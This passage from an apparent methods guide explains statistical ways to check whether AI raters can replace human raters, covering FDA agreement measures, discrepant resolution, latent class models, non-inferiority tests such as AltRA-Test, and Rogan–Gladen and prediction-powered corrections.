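The US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical tests before companies can sell them, and often has to judge a new test that was compared only with an older, fallible one. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) asks companies not to use the terms sensitivity and specificity for such a comparison. Instead, they should report positive percent agreement, the share of the old test's positives that the new test also marks positive, and negative percent agreement, the same share for negatives. The calculations are the same as for sensitivity and specificity, but a reader told that "the AI rater flagged 80% of the answers our reviewers flagged" is less likely to think it caught 80% of the harmful answers. These measures neither assume nor show which test is right, so if the two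 agree poorly, the new test may be worse or better than the old one.

To learn more, researchers need a better reference, such as an expert panel that sets criteria and applies them to every case. The FDA recommends creating such a standard independently of the new test's results, and ideally before collecting any specimens. This method assumes that the panel is more accurate than the people it checks and doesn't share the new test's mistakes. Experts who read an AI rater's explanation before judging a case themselves could easily adopt its mistakes.

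A composite reference combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule. *Multicenter Comparison of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests*, a study of chlamydia and gonorrhoea, ran four tests on every specimen. To evaluate each test, the researchers counted a specimen as positive if at least two of the other three tests were positive. They left out the test under evaluation so that it could not help confirm its own results. A composite still goes wrong when the other tests fail on the same specimens, so it is risky to build one from AI raters that share mistakes, as Kohli's nine models did.

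Doctors can also wait to see whether the disease develops. A team can run the code that a rater approved, or check a forecast after the event. This works only if the later outcome shows what was true at the time of the rating, and if the rating doesn't determine which outcomes the team sees. A team that blocks every action its AI rater flags will never see which of those actions would have been harmless.

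### Rechecking only the disagreements

It takes less work to recheck only the cases on which the two tests disagree, a method known as discrepant resolution. The FDA advises against correcting the results this way and uses an example with 220 patients to explain why.

| New test | Old test | Patients | Of whom truly ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
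| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The tests agree on 211 of the 220 patients (95.9%). Suppose the researchers apply a reference standard to the other nine and find that the new test was right about eight. If they correct the old test's results and recalculate, agreement rises to 219 of 220 (99.5%), and the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 ill patients. In fact it detected 44 of 51. The old test had also missed six of the seven ill patients that the new test missed, and nobody rechecked those six because the tests agreed on them.

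The procedure can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so even settling each of the nine cases by coin toss would raise agreement by about two percentage points on average.

To get a sound estimate, researchers have to apply the reference standard to a random sample of the agreements as well as to the disagreements. If they recheck only the disagreements, they can report those results separately and leave the original table unchanged. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, researchers retested 86 disputed results with a third test. The third test matched the new test in 55 cases and the older one in 31, and the researchers didn't reclassify any results.

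Rechecking the disagreements can, however, show which test is more accurate. When both tests are wrong about a patient, the error lowers their accuracy equally and doesn't affect the difference between them. In the FDA's example, the new test was right in eight disputed cases and the old one in one, so the new test was right about 7 more of the 220 patients, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. The disputed cases don't show how accurate either test is.

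Researchers who compare AI raters with people often do something similar informally. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3 model to score how well AI assistants support users' control over their own lives, and had 468 crowd workers assess 900 of the responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, compared with 0.32 between a single crowd worker and the average of the others. When the researchers read cases where o3 and the crowd disagreed, they tended to side with o3.

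They had written the scoring rules, so their opinion of how to apply them deserves some weight. But reading the disagreements can't reveal mistakes that o3 and the crowd shared. The gap between 0.58 and 0.32 could also arise simply because o3 was more consistent than individual crowd workers, which doesn't make it more accurate than their average.

### Latent class models

Latent class models estimate each rater's accuracy without a reference standard. They treat the true state of each item as unknown and find the error rates that best explain the pattern of the raters' verdicts.

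Two raters' verdicts on one set of items are not enough to estimate how accurate each rater is. The two-by-two table of their verdicts contains three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: each rater's sensitivity and specificity, and the share of items that are positive. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that a second set of items makes the estimates possible under three conditions. The share of positives must differ between the sets, each rater must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both, and the raters' errors must be independent among items with the same true state. The two tables then contain six independent proportions for six unknowns, because the second set adds only its own share of positives.

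A team could try this with a human and an AI rater on the outputs of two models, one of which fails more often. But it would be doubtful to assume that each rater is equally accurate on both models, because raters in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues caught the mistakes of strong models much less often.

With three raters, one set of items is enough, because their verdicts give seven proportions and there are seven unknowns to estimate. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a related method that estimates the true labels and each labeler's errors together. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) places its method for panels of AI raters in that tradition.

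Shared errors can make accuracy estimates badly wrong when a model assumes that raters err independently. Suppose half of a set of answers are harmful. Two AI raters are each right 80% of the time and always give the same verdict. A person is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of theirs, and so agrees with them on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the answers. If the AI raters made independent errors, they would sometimes disagree. Because they never do, the model estimates their accuracy at 100% and the person's at 74%, and it fits the data exactly.

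Real AI raters don't agree that closely, but their errors are far from independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent raters would. The correlation between leading models and much smaller open ones was only 0.07, so a mixed panel would violate the independence assumption less.

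Some of that 0.56 may come from mistakes in the benchmark's labels, because a wrong label makes every rater that judged the pair correctly look wrong. If 4% of the labels were wrong and three raters made independent errors on 4% of the pairs, each would appear about 92% accurate, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the correlation among ten raters built from small open models. But those raters were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so the check is weak evidence about raters that are rarely wrong.

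Running one AI rater many times doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) fits a latent class model to repeated ratings from a single model. The basic version of the method can work with a very poor rater, as long as the rater accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The smallest model tested accepted 79% of wrong answers, so a majority vote over its ratings would have approved most of those answers. The method allows for correlation between runs, but a wrong answer that the model accepts every time produces the same ratings as a correct one.

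Statisticians have developed latent class models that allow for shared errors. But according to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review by Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), models with different assumptions about how errors are shared can all fit the data well and still give different sensitivities and specificities. The FDA therefore recommends reporting the range of results under several models. If the range is wide, the team needs some true answers from another source.

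### When the criteria allow several right answers

All of these methods assume that each item has one true answer, which people may get wrong. But sometimes the instructions allow more than one answer. A careful rater may see that a sarcastic comment can reasonably be read as either toxic or harmless.

Suppose 30 of 100 comments can reasonably be read as either harmless or toxic, and both the people and an AI rater recognise the two readings. If they must choose one answer, the people might always choose "harmless" for these comments and the AI rater "toxic". They would then agree on at most 70% of the comments, although they see them all the same way. Another AI rater that misses the toxic reading altogether could agree with the people on all 100. The first rater is still better for a moderation team that wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic.

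Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term rating indeterminacy for cases where more than one answer could reasonably apply. They propose asking raters to mark every such answer, called a response set. The team testing the AI rater then compares how often people and the AI include each option, and decides for itself how to treat comments with two readings. They prove that response sets can't be recovered from forced choices unless the task tells raters what to do when several answers fit, for example by offering a clearly defined "maybe".

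They tested eight commercial models on 11 tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic or a summary is fluent. The models answered in both formats, but the existing human ratings were all forced choices. The researchers therefore had to assume how often a person who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and they repeated the analysis for a range of values. They could estimate this rate for the models, and on the fluency task it ranged from 0.10 to 0.53.

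In their toxicity example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight models by forced-choice agreement, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. But when the models were judged by whether they would remove the same comments as people, Mistral Small ranked first and Claude did 30% worse than it. The researchers modeled the human response sets instead of collecting them, so the 30% shows how much harm forced choices can do, and the usual harm may be smaller. These models are also old, but newer ones still have to pick one answer when two fit.

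In the experiments, collecting both forced choices and response sets for only 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. Where only forced choices exist, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the full spread of human answers with the spread of the AI rater's answers over repeated runs, instead of reducing each item to a majority label. This comparison worked nearly as well as using response sets until the assumed figure for people reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

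### When human preference is the target

If a developer wants to know which answer its users prefer, the users as a group can't be wrong. An AI rater that picks the other answer is mistaken, however good its reasons. But a single user can be a poor guide to the rest, and an AI rater may predict the majority's preference better than one person does.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports such a case, in which people and a language model judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Pairs of people agreed 56% of the time, and the model agreed with the human majority 72% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority is usually easier to match than another individual. A fairer benchmark for the model's 72% is the average share of people who sided with the majority, which was 65%. This slightly favors the humans, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.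 The next section describes formal tests for this kind of comparison.

Individual ratings can also be wrong when people were in a hurry or misread the text. The remedy is to collect more careful ratings from the people whose preferences matter. Ratings from a panel of experts would measure the experts' preferences instead.

### The argument that the AI rater is better

When an AI rater disagrees with people, its defenders may be right that the people are wrong. But to conclude that the AI rater should replace those people, the defenders need to establish all of the following.

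1. There is a fact that doesn't depend on either rater's opinion. A calculated value is right or wrong whoever checks it. Where the target is human preference, the AI rater can at most be better than individual people at predicting what people prefer.
2. People make enough mistakes to leave room for improvement. If they are wrong on 2% of the answers, no AI rater can be more than 2 points more accurate. A team can measure the human error rate with items whose answers it knows.
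3. The AI rater is right in most of the disagreements. Being consistent doesn't establish this, and neither does agreeing with other AI raters, which may share its errors.
4. Whoever settles the disagreements is independent of both raters. Experts should decide without knowing which verdict came from the AI and without reading its explanation. Another language model is a poor arbiter unless the team has shown that its errors are unrelated to the AI rater's.
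5. The advantage covers the errors that matter in actual use. Greater overall accuracy can hide missed harm, so the team should count the AI rater's wins and losses separately for harmful and harmless items, using a realistic mix of items and the same kind of people that the AI rater would replace.

The best evidence comes from facts that neither rater helped establish, such as planted errors, the results of running a program, or later events. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands provided such evidence, but only for dangerous commands.

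Where no such facts are available, a careful expert panel can supply the evidence at moderate cost. In the example at the start of this section, people and the AI rater disagree on 14% of the answers, and the AI rater is right in 68% of those disagreements. If a panel judged 100 of these disagreements, chosen at random, it would side with the AI rater about 68 times, far more than chance would produce if people and the AI rater were equally accurate. To learn how accurate the AI rater is, the panel also has to examine some answers on which the two agree. In 300 of those, it would expect to find about two shared mistakes, compared with about 30 if the AI rater had learned every human error in training.

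## Statistical tests for replacing a human rater

A team that compares an AI rater with the people it would replace needs a rule for deciding when the AI is close enough. Finding no significant difference between them isn't enough, because a small study can miss a large difference. For example, if people judge 80% of 50 answers correctly and an AI rater judges 70% of another 50 correctly, the difference isn't significant. But its 95% confidence interval runs from 27 points worse than people to 7 points better, so the study is too small to show whether the AI is close enough.

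An ordinary statistical test starts from the assumption that the two raters are equal, and rejecting it takes a lot of data. A poor AI rater is therefore more likely to "pass" when a team labels fewer answers. The rule behind the "weak pass" in Tang and Qu's grammar experiment had this weakness.

### Non-inferiority, equivalence and the margin

Medical researchers reverse the burden of proof. In a non-inferiority test, they start by assuming that the new treatment is worse than the old one by at least a margin δ, which they fix in advance, and the data have to show otherwise. In an equivalence test, the data have to rule out a difference of δ or more in either direction. For an AI rater, the claims to establish are

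non-inferiority: AI − human > −δ

equivalence: −δ < AI − human < δ.

Researchers usually test equivalence with two one-sided tests, one for each direction, and the AI rater has to pass both. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. For non-inferiority, only the lower end of the interval matters.

In the following examples, people are right 80% of the time, and the people and the AI rater judge separate samples of the same size.

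| | AI right on 70% of 50 answers | AI right on 78% of 1,200 answers | AI right on 86% of 1,200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% interval for AI minus human, in points | −24.2 to 4.2 | −4.7 to 0.7 | 3.5 to 8.5 |
| Significant difference in an ordinary test | No | No | Yes |
| Non-inferior, margin of 3 points | No | No | Yes |
| Non-inferior, margin of 5 points | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equivalent, margin of 5 points | No | Yes | No |

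On the same data, the rater with 78% accuracy fails with a margin of 3 points and passes with a margin of 5. A team that picks the margin after seeing the interval can often get the result it wants.

The margin should be the largest loss that is acceptable for the decision. In drug trials, researchers often set it to a fraction of the old drug's advantage over a placebo, so that a new drug can't pass if it loses most of that benefit. Here, the counterpart of a placebo is a rater that guesses. If guessing gives 50% accuracy and people reach 80%, a margin of 5 points allows an AI rater to lose up to a sixth of people's 30-point advantage over guessing.

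A smaller margin requires more answers. If the people and the AI rater are both actually right 80% of the time, a team needs about 800 answers per rater for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 points, and about 3,200 with a margin of 2.5 points.

The rater with 86% accuracy fails the equivalence test because its accuracy is above the range the test allows. An equivalence test makes sense when AI ratings should reproduce the variety of human opinion, but a team looking for a replacement usually wants a non-inferiority test.

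### The Alternative Annotator Test

These examples assume that somebody knows the correct answers. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a non-inferiority test for when nobody does. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and the AI rater labels them too. The researcher then sets one person aside, say Ann, and uses the remaining people as the reference. For each item, the researcher checks whether Ann's label or the AI's matches more of the others' labels. (With numerical scores, the researcher checks which is closer to the others.)

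Suppose the AI does better than Ann, a human rater, on 15 of 100 items, Ann does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the AI is at least as good as Ann on 80% of the items, and Ann is at least as good as the AI on 85%. Because the AI is cheaper, the researcher subtracts an allowance ε from Ann's figure. With ε = 0.1, the AI's 80% must be significantly higher than 75%, and it isn't (p ≈ 0.20). With ε = 0.2, the threshold drops to 65%, and the AI's score is significantly higher (p < 0.01).

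The researcher repeats this for every person, corrects for the number of tests, and calculates the winning rate, which is the share of people the AI has beaten. The AI passes if its winning rate is at least 0.5. Counting people instead of averaging their scores prevents one very weak rater from deciding the result. For example, if three people score 80, 80 and 20 on an exam and an AI scores 70, the AI beats their average of 60 but only one of the three people.

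Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The choice can decide whether a model passes. They tried a range of values with four models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. The models passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3 and failed on almost every dataset when it was below 0.05.

The recommended values of ε give an AI rater the most leeway against experts, whose judgment is hardest to replace, because ε allows for the cost of human raters and experts are expensive. In medicine, the margin depends instead on how much harm a loss of quality would do. Calderon and colleagues say researchers may also consider the consequences of mistakes, so a team replacing experts who review dangerous answers might well choose an ε far below 0.2.

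When nearly all items deserve the same label, ties can let an AI rater pass without distinguishing between items. In one of the datasets, experts rated how consistent summaries were with the original articles, and 89% of their scores were 5 out of 5. An AI rater that gave every summary a 5 would pass, just as a rater that approves everything gets high agreement when failures are rare. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting items in inverse proportion to how common their labels are.

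### Replacing one member of a group

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, tested whether an AI rater could join a group of people without changing how much the group agrees. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of Cohen's kappa that works for any number of raters:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

The procedure needs two separate groups of people who rate the same items. The researcher calculates alpha for the first group, then replaces its members with the AI rater one at a time and recalculates alpha after each replacement. Repeating this on hundreds of random resamples of the items shows how much the results vary. The margin for an acceptable change in alpha is a chosen fraction of the difference between the two human groups' alphas, on the reasoning that a change no larger than the normal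 variation between groups of people is harmless. If two one-sided tests show that the average change is within the margin, the AI rater counts as statistically indistinguishable from a person.

He and colleagues applied this to GPT-4o mini on two sets of 100 items. On film ratings, with 19 people in each group, alpha was 0.199 with or without the AI, and the AI passed (p = 0.004). On truthfulness ratings of political statements about COVID-19, with 43 people in each group, the AI failed (p = 0.155), although alpha rose slightly, from 0.098 to 0.100.

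He and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of fact-checking. But failing an equivalence test shows only that the data can't rule out a difference larger than the margin. The margin was itself very uncertain, averaging 0.034 over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.030. Replacing one person in a group of 43 also changes alpha very little. Random labels lowered it only from 0.098 to 0.090 and came closer to passing (p = 0.092) than the AI did.

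The method has two further weaknesses. If the two human groups have the same alpha, the margin is zero and nothing can pass. The formula for the tests also treats each resample as a new observation, so running more resamples can lower the p-value without adding any ratings. On the film ratings, p-values tended to fall as the number of resamples grew.

### AltRA-Test

Both procedures require researchers to know who gave each rating, and they need raters who have rated many of the same items. Crowd-sourced data often meet neither condition. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a non-inferiority test that needs only that each item have at least three human ratings, whoever gave them.

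1. Draw a random sample of the items, as large as the original set, allowing repeats.
2. For each sampled item, draw three of its human ratings at random. Together these form the human panel.
3. Replace one of the three ratings, chosen at random, with the AI's rating. This gives the mixed panel.
4. Calculate alpha for the human panel (R_h) and the mixed panel (R_m), and set the margin to 0.1 × (1 − R_h).
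5. Repeat several hundred times. The AI passes if R_m plus the margin is greater than R_h in at least 95% of the repeats.

The margin lets disagreement rise by a tenth. If people have an alpha of 0.9, the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.89, and if they have an alpha of 0.6, it may fall to 0.56. (For larger panels the margin shrinks, because replacing one rating of many has less effect.)

To judge whether a tenth is acceptable, it helps to work out how much more often the AI itself can disagree with people. Suppose two people disagree on 20% of items. A panel of two people and the AI contains one pair of people and two pairs of a person and the AI. If the AI disagrees with people on 23% of items, average disagreement is (20 + 23 + 23) / 3 = 22%, a tenth more than before. So the AI may disagree with people up to 15% more often than they disagree with each other, provided that it uses each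 label about as often as they do.

Omar and colleagues chose the figure of 0.1 using simulated raters whose true accuracy they knew. With 200 items, their test passed 98% of the AI raters that were better than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were worse. When they compared it with the two earlier procedures at the same rate of wrong acceptances, below 5%, their test accepted more of the better raters. They adapted the earlier procedures where necessary to make the comparison fair.

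They then tested 18 AI raters on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, which asks the model to reason before answering, the AI raters passed in 71 of 201 combinations of rater and dataset (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is somewhat inflated, because trying several prompts gives an unsuitable rater several chances to pass by luck. A team should choose its prompt on one set of items and run the test on another.

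The dataset mattered more than the model. Every rater passed when guessing a restaurant review's star rating. None passed on four other datasets, including one where raters judged how persuasive an argument was. On that dataset, replacing one person in three with Gemini 3.1 Pro cut alpha from 0.31 to 0.06. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets, while two small Llama models passed on only 2 of 12. Eleven of the 18 raters were small open models, so the overall pass rate understates what stronger models can do.

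Omar and colleagues could check the test's verdicts on one dataset of photographs to classify, because it had an answer key. People were right 94% of the time on average. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works on a task where people are rarely wrong, but it may not work as well where they often make mistakes.

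About 100 items were often enough for a rater to pass. Raters that passed with 300 items typically needed at least 111. In simulations with four possible labels, 88% of the better raters passed with 100 items. With two labels, such as harmful and harmless, only 82% passed with 200 items, so safety teams should plan for more.

Omar and colleagues built an equivalence version of the test, which an AI also fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin. In the simulations, the share of better-than-human raters that passed fell from 98.4% to 3.0%. This version also needs far more data. With a slightly wider margin, it accepted raters exactly as good as people only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% of the time with 300.

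### One human against the average of many

Many claims about AI raters rest on a simpler comparison that can be badly unfair. Suppose 16 experts score a set of answers, and the average correlation between two experts is 0.2. If an AI rater's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the average of all 16 experts' scores, the AI seems to agree with the experts twice as well as they agree with one another.

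But an average of 16 scores contains much less noise than a single score, which makes it easier to match. If each expert reports the true quality plus independent noise, and r is the correlation between two experts, the correlation between one expert and the average of n others is

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.2 and n = 16, this is 0.4. The AI rater is exactly as good as one typical expert, and its apparent advantage comes entirely from comparing it with an average.

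The fair method is to compare the AI's scores and one person's scores with the average of the other people's scores, and to repeat this for each person. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study where advertisements might fit into a chatbot's answers. Thirty-six people and several AI raters scored how well different kinds of product suited different places in the text. GPT-5's scores had a rank correlation of about 0.66 with the human average, which is hard to interpret alone. But in 29 of the 36 comparisons, GPT-5 matched the average of the remaining people better than the person left out did, which is direct evidence that it predicted the group's opinion better than most individuals could.

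Rater equivalence expresses an AI rater's performance as the number of people whose combined judgment does equally well. The researcher draws panels of one, two, three or more people, scores each panel's combined judgment against the judgments of people outside the panel, and finds the panel size that matches the AI's score.

| Experts in the panel | Correlation with the average of 16 other experts |
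|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.73 |

An AI rater with a correlation of 0.70 would be worth slightly more than six experts. This figure is a number of people, unlike the effective votes of an AI panel.

Rater equivalence depends on what the researcher measures. When choosing between English sentences, Tang and Qu's AI models outperformed a panel of five people on overall agreement but did worse than one person at finding wrong labels. Rater equivalence also depends on who the people are, since an AI that matches six hurried crowd workers may do worse than one expert. If the experts share a bias, larger panels will reproduce it, and so will an AI rater that predicts their judgments well.

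### Objections to the tests

The margin in AltRA-Test grows as people agree less, so poor human ratings can make the test easier to pass. For example, if two people disagree on 45% of the items in a yes-or-no task where both answers are equally common, their alpha is 0.10. The AI can then pass while disagreeing with them on almost 52% of the items, which is more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

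Omar and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. A rater giving random labels never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed 62% to 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05. They therefore recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. That excludes some of the judgments developers would most like to automate, such as people's preferences between AI-generated images, videos and voices, where Omar and colleagues found an alpha of 0.12 or lower. Alpha was also below 0.2 in both datasets that He and colleagues used.

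Calderon and colleagues recommend the opposite for their own test, a smaller allowance when people agree poorly. A generous margin is reasonable if people disagree because their tastes differ, but too lenient if they were careless. Alpha doesn't measure which is the cause, so a team should find out why its raters disagree before it sets the margin.

Passing also shows only how the AI compares with the people who took part. AltRA-Test replaces a randomly chosen rating, so an AI that passes is roughly as good as a typical member of the group. If the group consists of crowd workers, a pass doesn't justify replacing experts. When a team has only one trusted expert, Calderon and colleagues suggest checking whether the AI or cheaper human raters match that expert better. This helps the team choose who or what should rate the remaining items, but they warn that a team can make almost any AI look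 good by recruiting weak human raters.

Even with careful raters, these tests measure agreement, not truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed labels, a rater that always gives the majority's answer scores at least as well as every person on every item by their measure. This holds even where the majority is wrong. In AltRA-Test, 49 of the 71 passing raters raised the panel's agreement, which could mean they were more accurate than the person they replaced or merely more conventional.

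An AI rater can pass a statistical test on a whole group of raters and still be a poor substitute for some of its members. Omar and colleagues examined a dataset in which 123 people had rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed when the panels were drawn from all the raters. When they ran the test separately in 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one of the four models passed in every group. The other three failed among the 22 Latinx raters.

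These failures were narrow, and some would be expected by chance. A model with a 95% chance of passing in each group would pass in all 13 only about half the time if the results were independent. The three models' failures also aren't independent evidence, since they all depend on the same 22 people. But the simulations confirm the risk. When a large group and a small one had different opinions, an AI rater that followed only the large group usually passed, and one that followed only the small group rarely did.

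The average can also hide differences between kinds of judgment. In Calderon and colleagues' data, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed overall at describing photographs of skin lesions. When the researchers tested each feature separately, all the models they tried passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, which doctors also check when looking for melanoma.

None of the three procedures shows whether an AI rater's errors are random or systematic. A team comparing models should set its margin for the quantity it will report, such as the difference between two models' failure rates, and test whether the AI ratings reproduce the figure from human ratings within that margin.

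Finally, a passing result applies only to items like those in the sample, so a team needs to use a representative sample and retest when the items change. It should also keep comparing new AI raters with people. If each new rater only has to be within 5 points of the previous one, accuracy could fall by 20 points after four replacements, even if every rater passed its test.

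## Combining AI ratings with a sample checked by humans

An AI rater that isn't good enough to replace people can still save them work. To measure an average, a team can have people rate a small sample, use those ratings to estimate the AI's errors, and correct the AI's average. To judge individual items, the team can keep the AI's verdicts where they are reliable and send the rest to people.

### Correcting a measured rate

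The earlier formula for the rate that a rater reports simplifies to J × true rate + 1 − specificity, where J is Youden's J. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / J.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The rater from the first section has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 95% and a measured harm rate of 12.5%. The correction gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.10, the true rate.

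Lee and colleagues apply the correction to AI raters. People label a calibration set, and the team uses it to estimate the rater's sensitivity and specificity. These estimates add uncertainty of their own. If the AI has rated a very large number of other items, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[(1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / J²,

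where θ is the true rate and the calibration set contains m₀ negative and m₁ positive items. Because of the J² at the bottom, a weak rater needs far more labels than a good one.

In one of their examples, about 200 human labels are enough to estimate how often a model answers correctly, with a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. The AI rater accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and it accepted 30% of the answers overall. It would accept the same share if every answer were wrong, so the corrected accuracy is zero. The interval is short partly because it can't extend below zero. If half of the answers were correct, an interval 10 points wide would require about 640 labels with the same rater. People could reach that precision without an AI rater by labeling about 385 randomly chosen answers.

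Lee and colleagues work out when the correction gives a better estimate than using the same human labels directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and the true rate must not be too close to 0 or 1. If both are 90%, for example, the true rate must lie between 17% and 83%. They tested seven raters on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, and none met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it.

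When failures are rare, the correction depends heavily on the estimate of specificity. The eager rater from the section on rare failures flagged 4.8% of answers when 2% were harmful. With its true specificity of 96.9%, the correction gives the true rate of 2%. If the team's estimate of specificity were one point too low, the corrected rate would be 0.9%. To estimate a specificity of 97% to within one point, people have to label about 1,100 harmless answers.

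### Adding a human correction to the AI average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) proposed a more general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It works for scores as well as yes-or-no verdicts, and it doesn't require sensitivity or specificity:

corrected average = AI average on the unchecked items + average of (human score − AI score) on the checked items.

Suppose an AI rater gives 10,000 answers an average score of 7.2. People and the AI both rate another 200 answers drawn at random from the same source, and the average is 6.5 from people and 7.4 from the AI. The correction is −0.9, so the corrected average is 6.3. This method works however the AI rater is biased, provided that the checked items are a random sample of the items the team wants to measure.

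With this correction, rater A is the better choice of the two raters in the section on systematic error. Rater A's scores were a point too high, but the correction removes that offset, and the error varied little from item to item. Rater B's scores were right on average, but their errors had a standard deviation of 1.5. With 100 human ratings and a very large number of AI ratings, the corrected average has a 95% margin of ±0.06 for rater A and ±0.29 for rater B. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 2, the 100 human ratings alone would give a margin of ±0.39.

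With a poor AI rater, this method can be less precise than human ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves the problem by giving the AI ratings a weight w:

corrected average = human average on the checked items + w × (AI average on the unchecked items − AI average on the checked items).

In the example, the AI rated the 200 checked answers slightly higher than the rest (7.4 against 7.2). The sample was probably a little better than usual, so the human average of 6.5 is probably a little high. A weight of 1 subtracts the full 0.2 from the human average, as in the original method, while a weight of 0 ignores the AI ratings. The weighted method uses the weight that minimizes the variance, so with large samples it is never less precise than human labels alone.

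The following table compares the methods when a model's true accuracy is 50%, people label 200 random answers, and the AI rates a very large number. The figures are 95% margins in percentage points.

| | Sensitivity 95%, specificity 95% | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 70% | Sensitivity 70%, specificity 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 | ±6.9 | ±6.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.4 | ±8.9 | ±21.9 |
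| Prediction-powered, w = 1 | ±3.1 | ±6.0 | ±8.2 |
| Prediction-powered, best w | ±3.0 | ±5.5 | ±6.6 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worst because it uses the 200 labels only to estimate the rater's error rates. It does not use the number of those 200 answers that people accepted, which is also evidence about the model's accuracy.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this order holds in general for large samples. For yes-or-no ratings with a randomly chosen calibration set, no method is more precise than the one with the best weight. For graded scores, a team can sometimes do better by estimating the average human score for each AI score separately, because the relationship between the two may not be a straight line.

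They also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes (41 to 49 per pair of models) for calibration. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the best weight and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which covers most of the possible range. By the usual formula, the calibration votes alone would have given intervals about 0.25 wide, so the two AI raters, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, seem to have added nothing. Their estimated J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46.

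An important advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it can reuse old labels. Suppose a team's calibration set comes from a period when 80% of answers were correct, and only 50% are correct now. In both periods, the rater accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. It accepted 78% of the old answers, so the prediction-powered correction adds 80 − 78 = 2 points. It accepts 60% of the new answers, so the prediction-powered estimate is 62%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the correct figure of (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 50%.

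### When two models share a calibration set

A team that uses one model's calibration set to correct the ratings of another needs no new human labels when a new model comes out. But if the rater's error rates differ between the models, this can be worse than no correction.

Suppose two models are each right 50% of the time. The rater accepts 90% of the correct answers from both, but it rejects 70% of the first model's wrong answers and only 50% of the second's.

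| | First model | Second model | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Raw AI ratings | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Both corrected with the first model's error rates | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

When the same sensitivity and specificity are used for both models, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. The correction enlarges the gap whether or not it is real, and can't reverse its sign. If the wrong model scores higher in the raw ratings, its lead will therefore be larger after correction.

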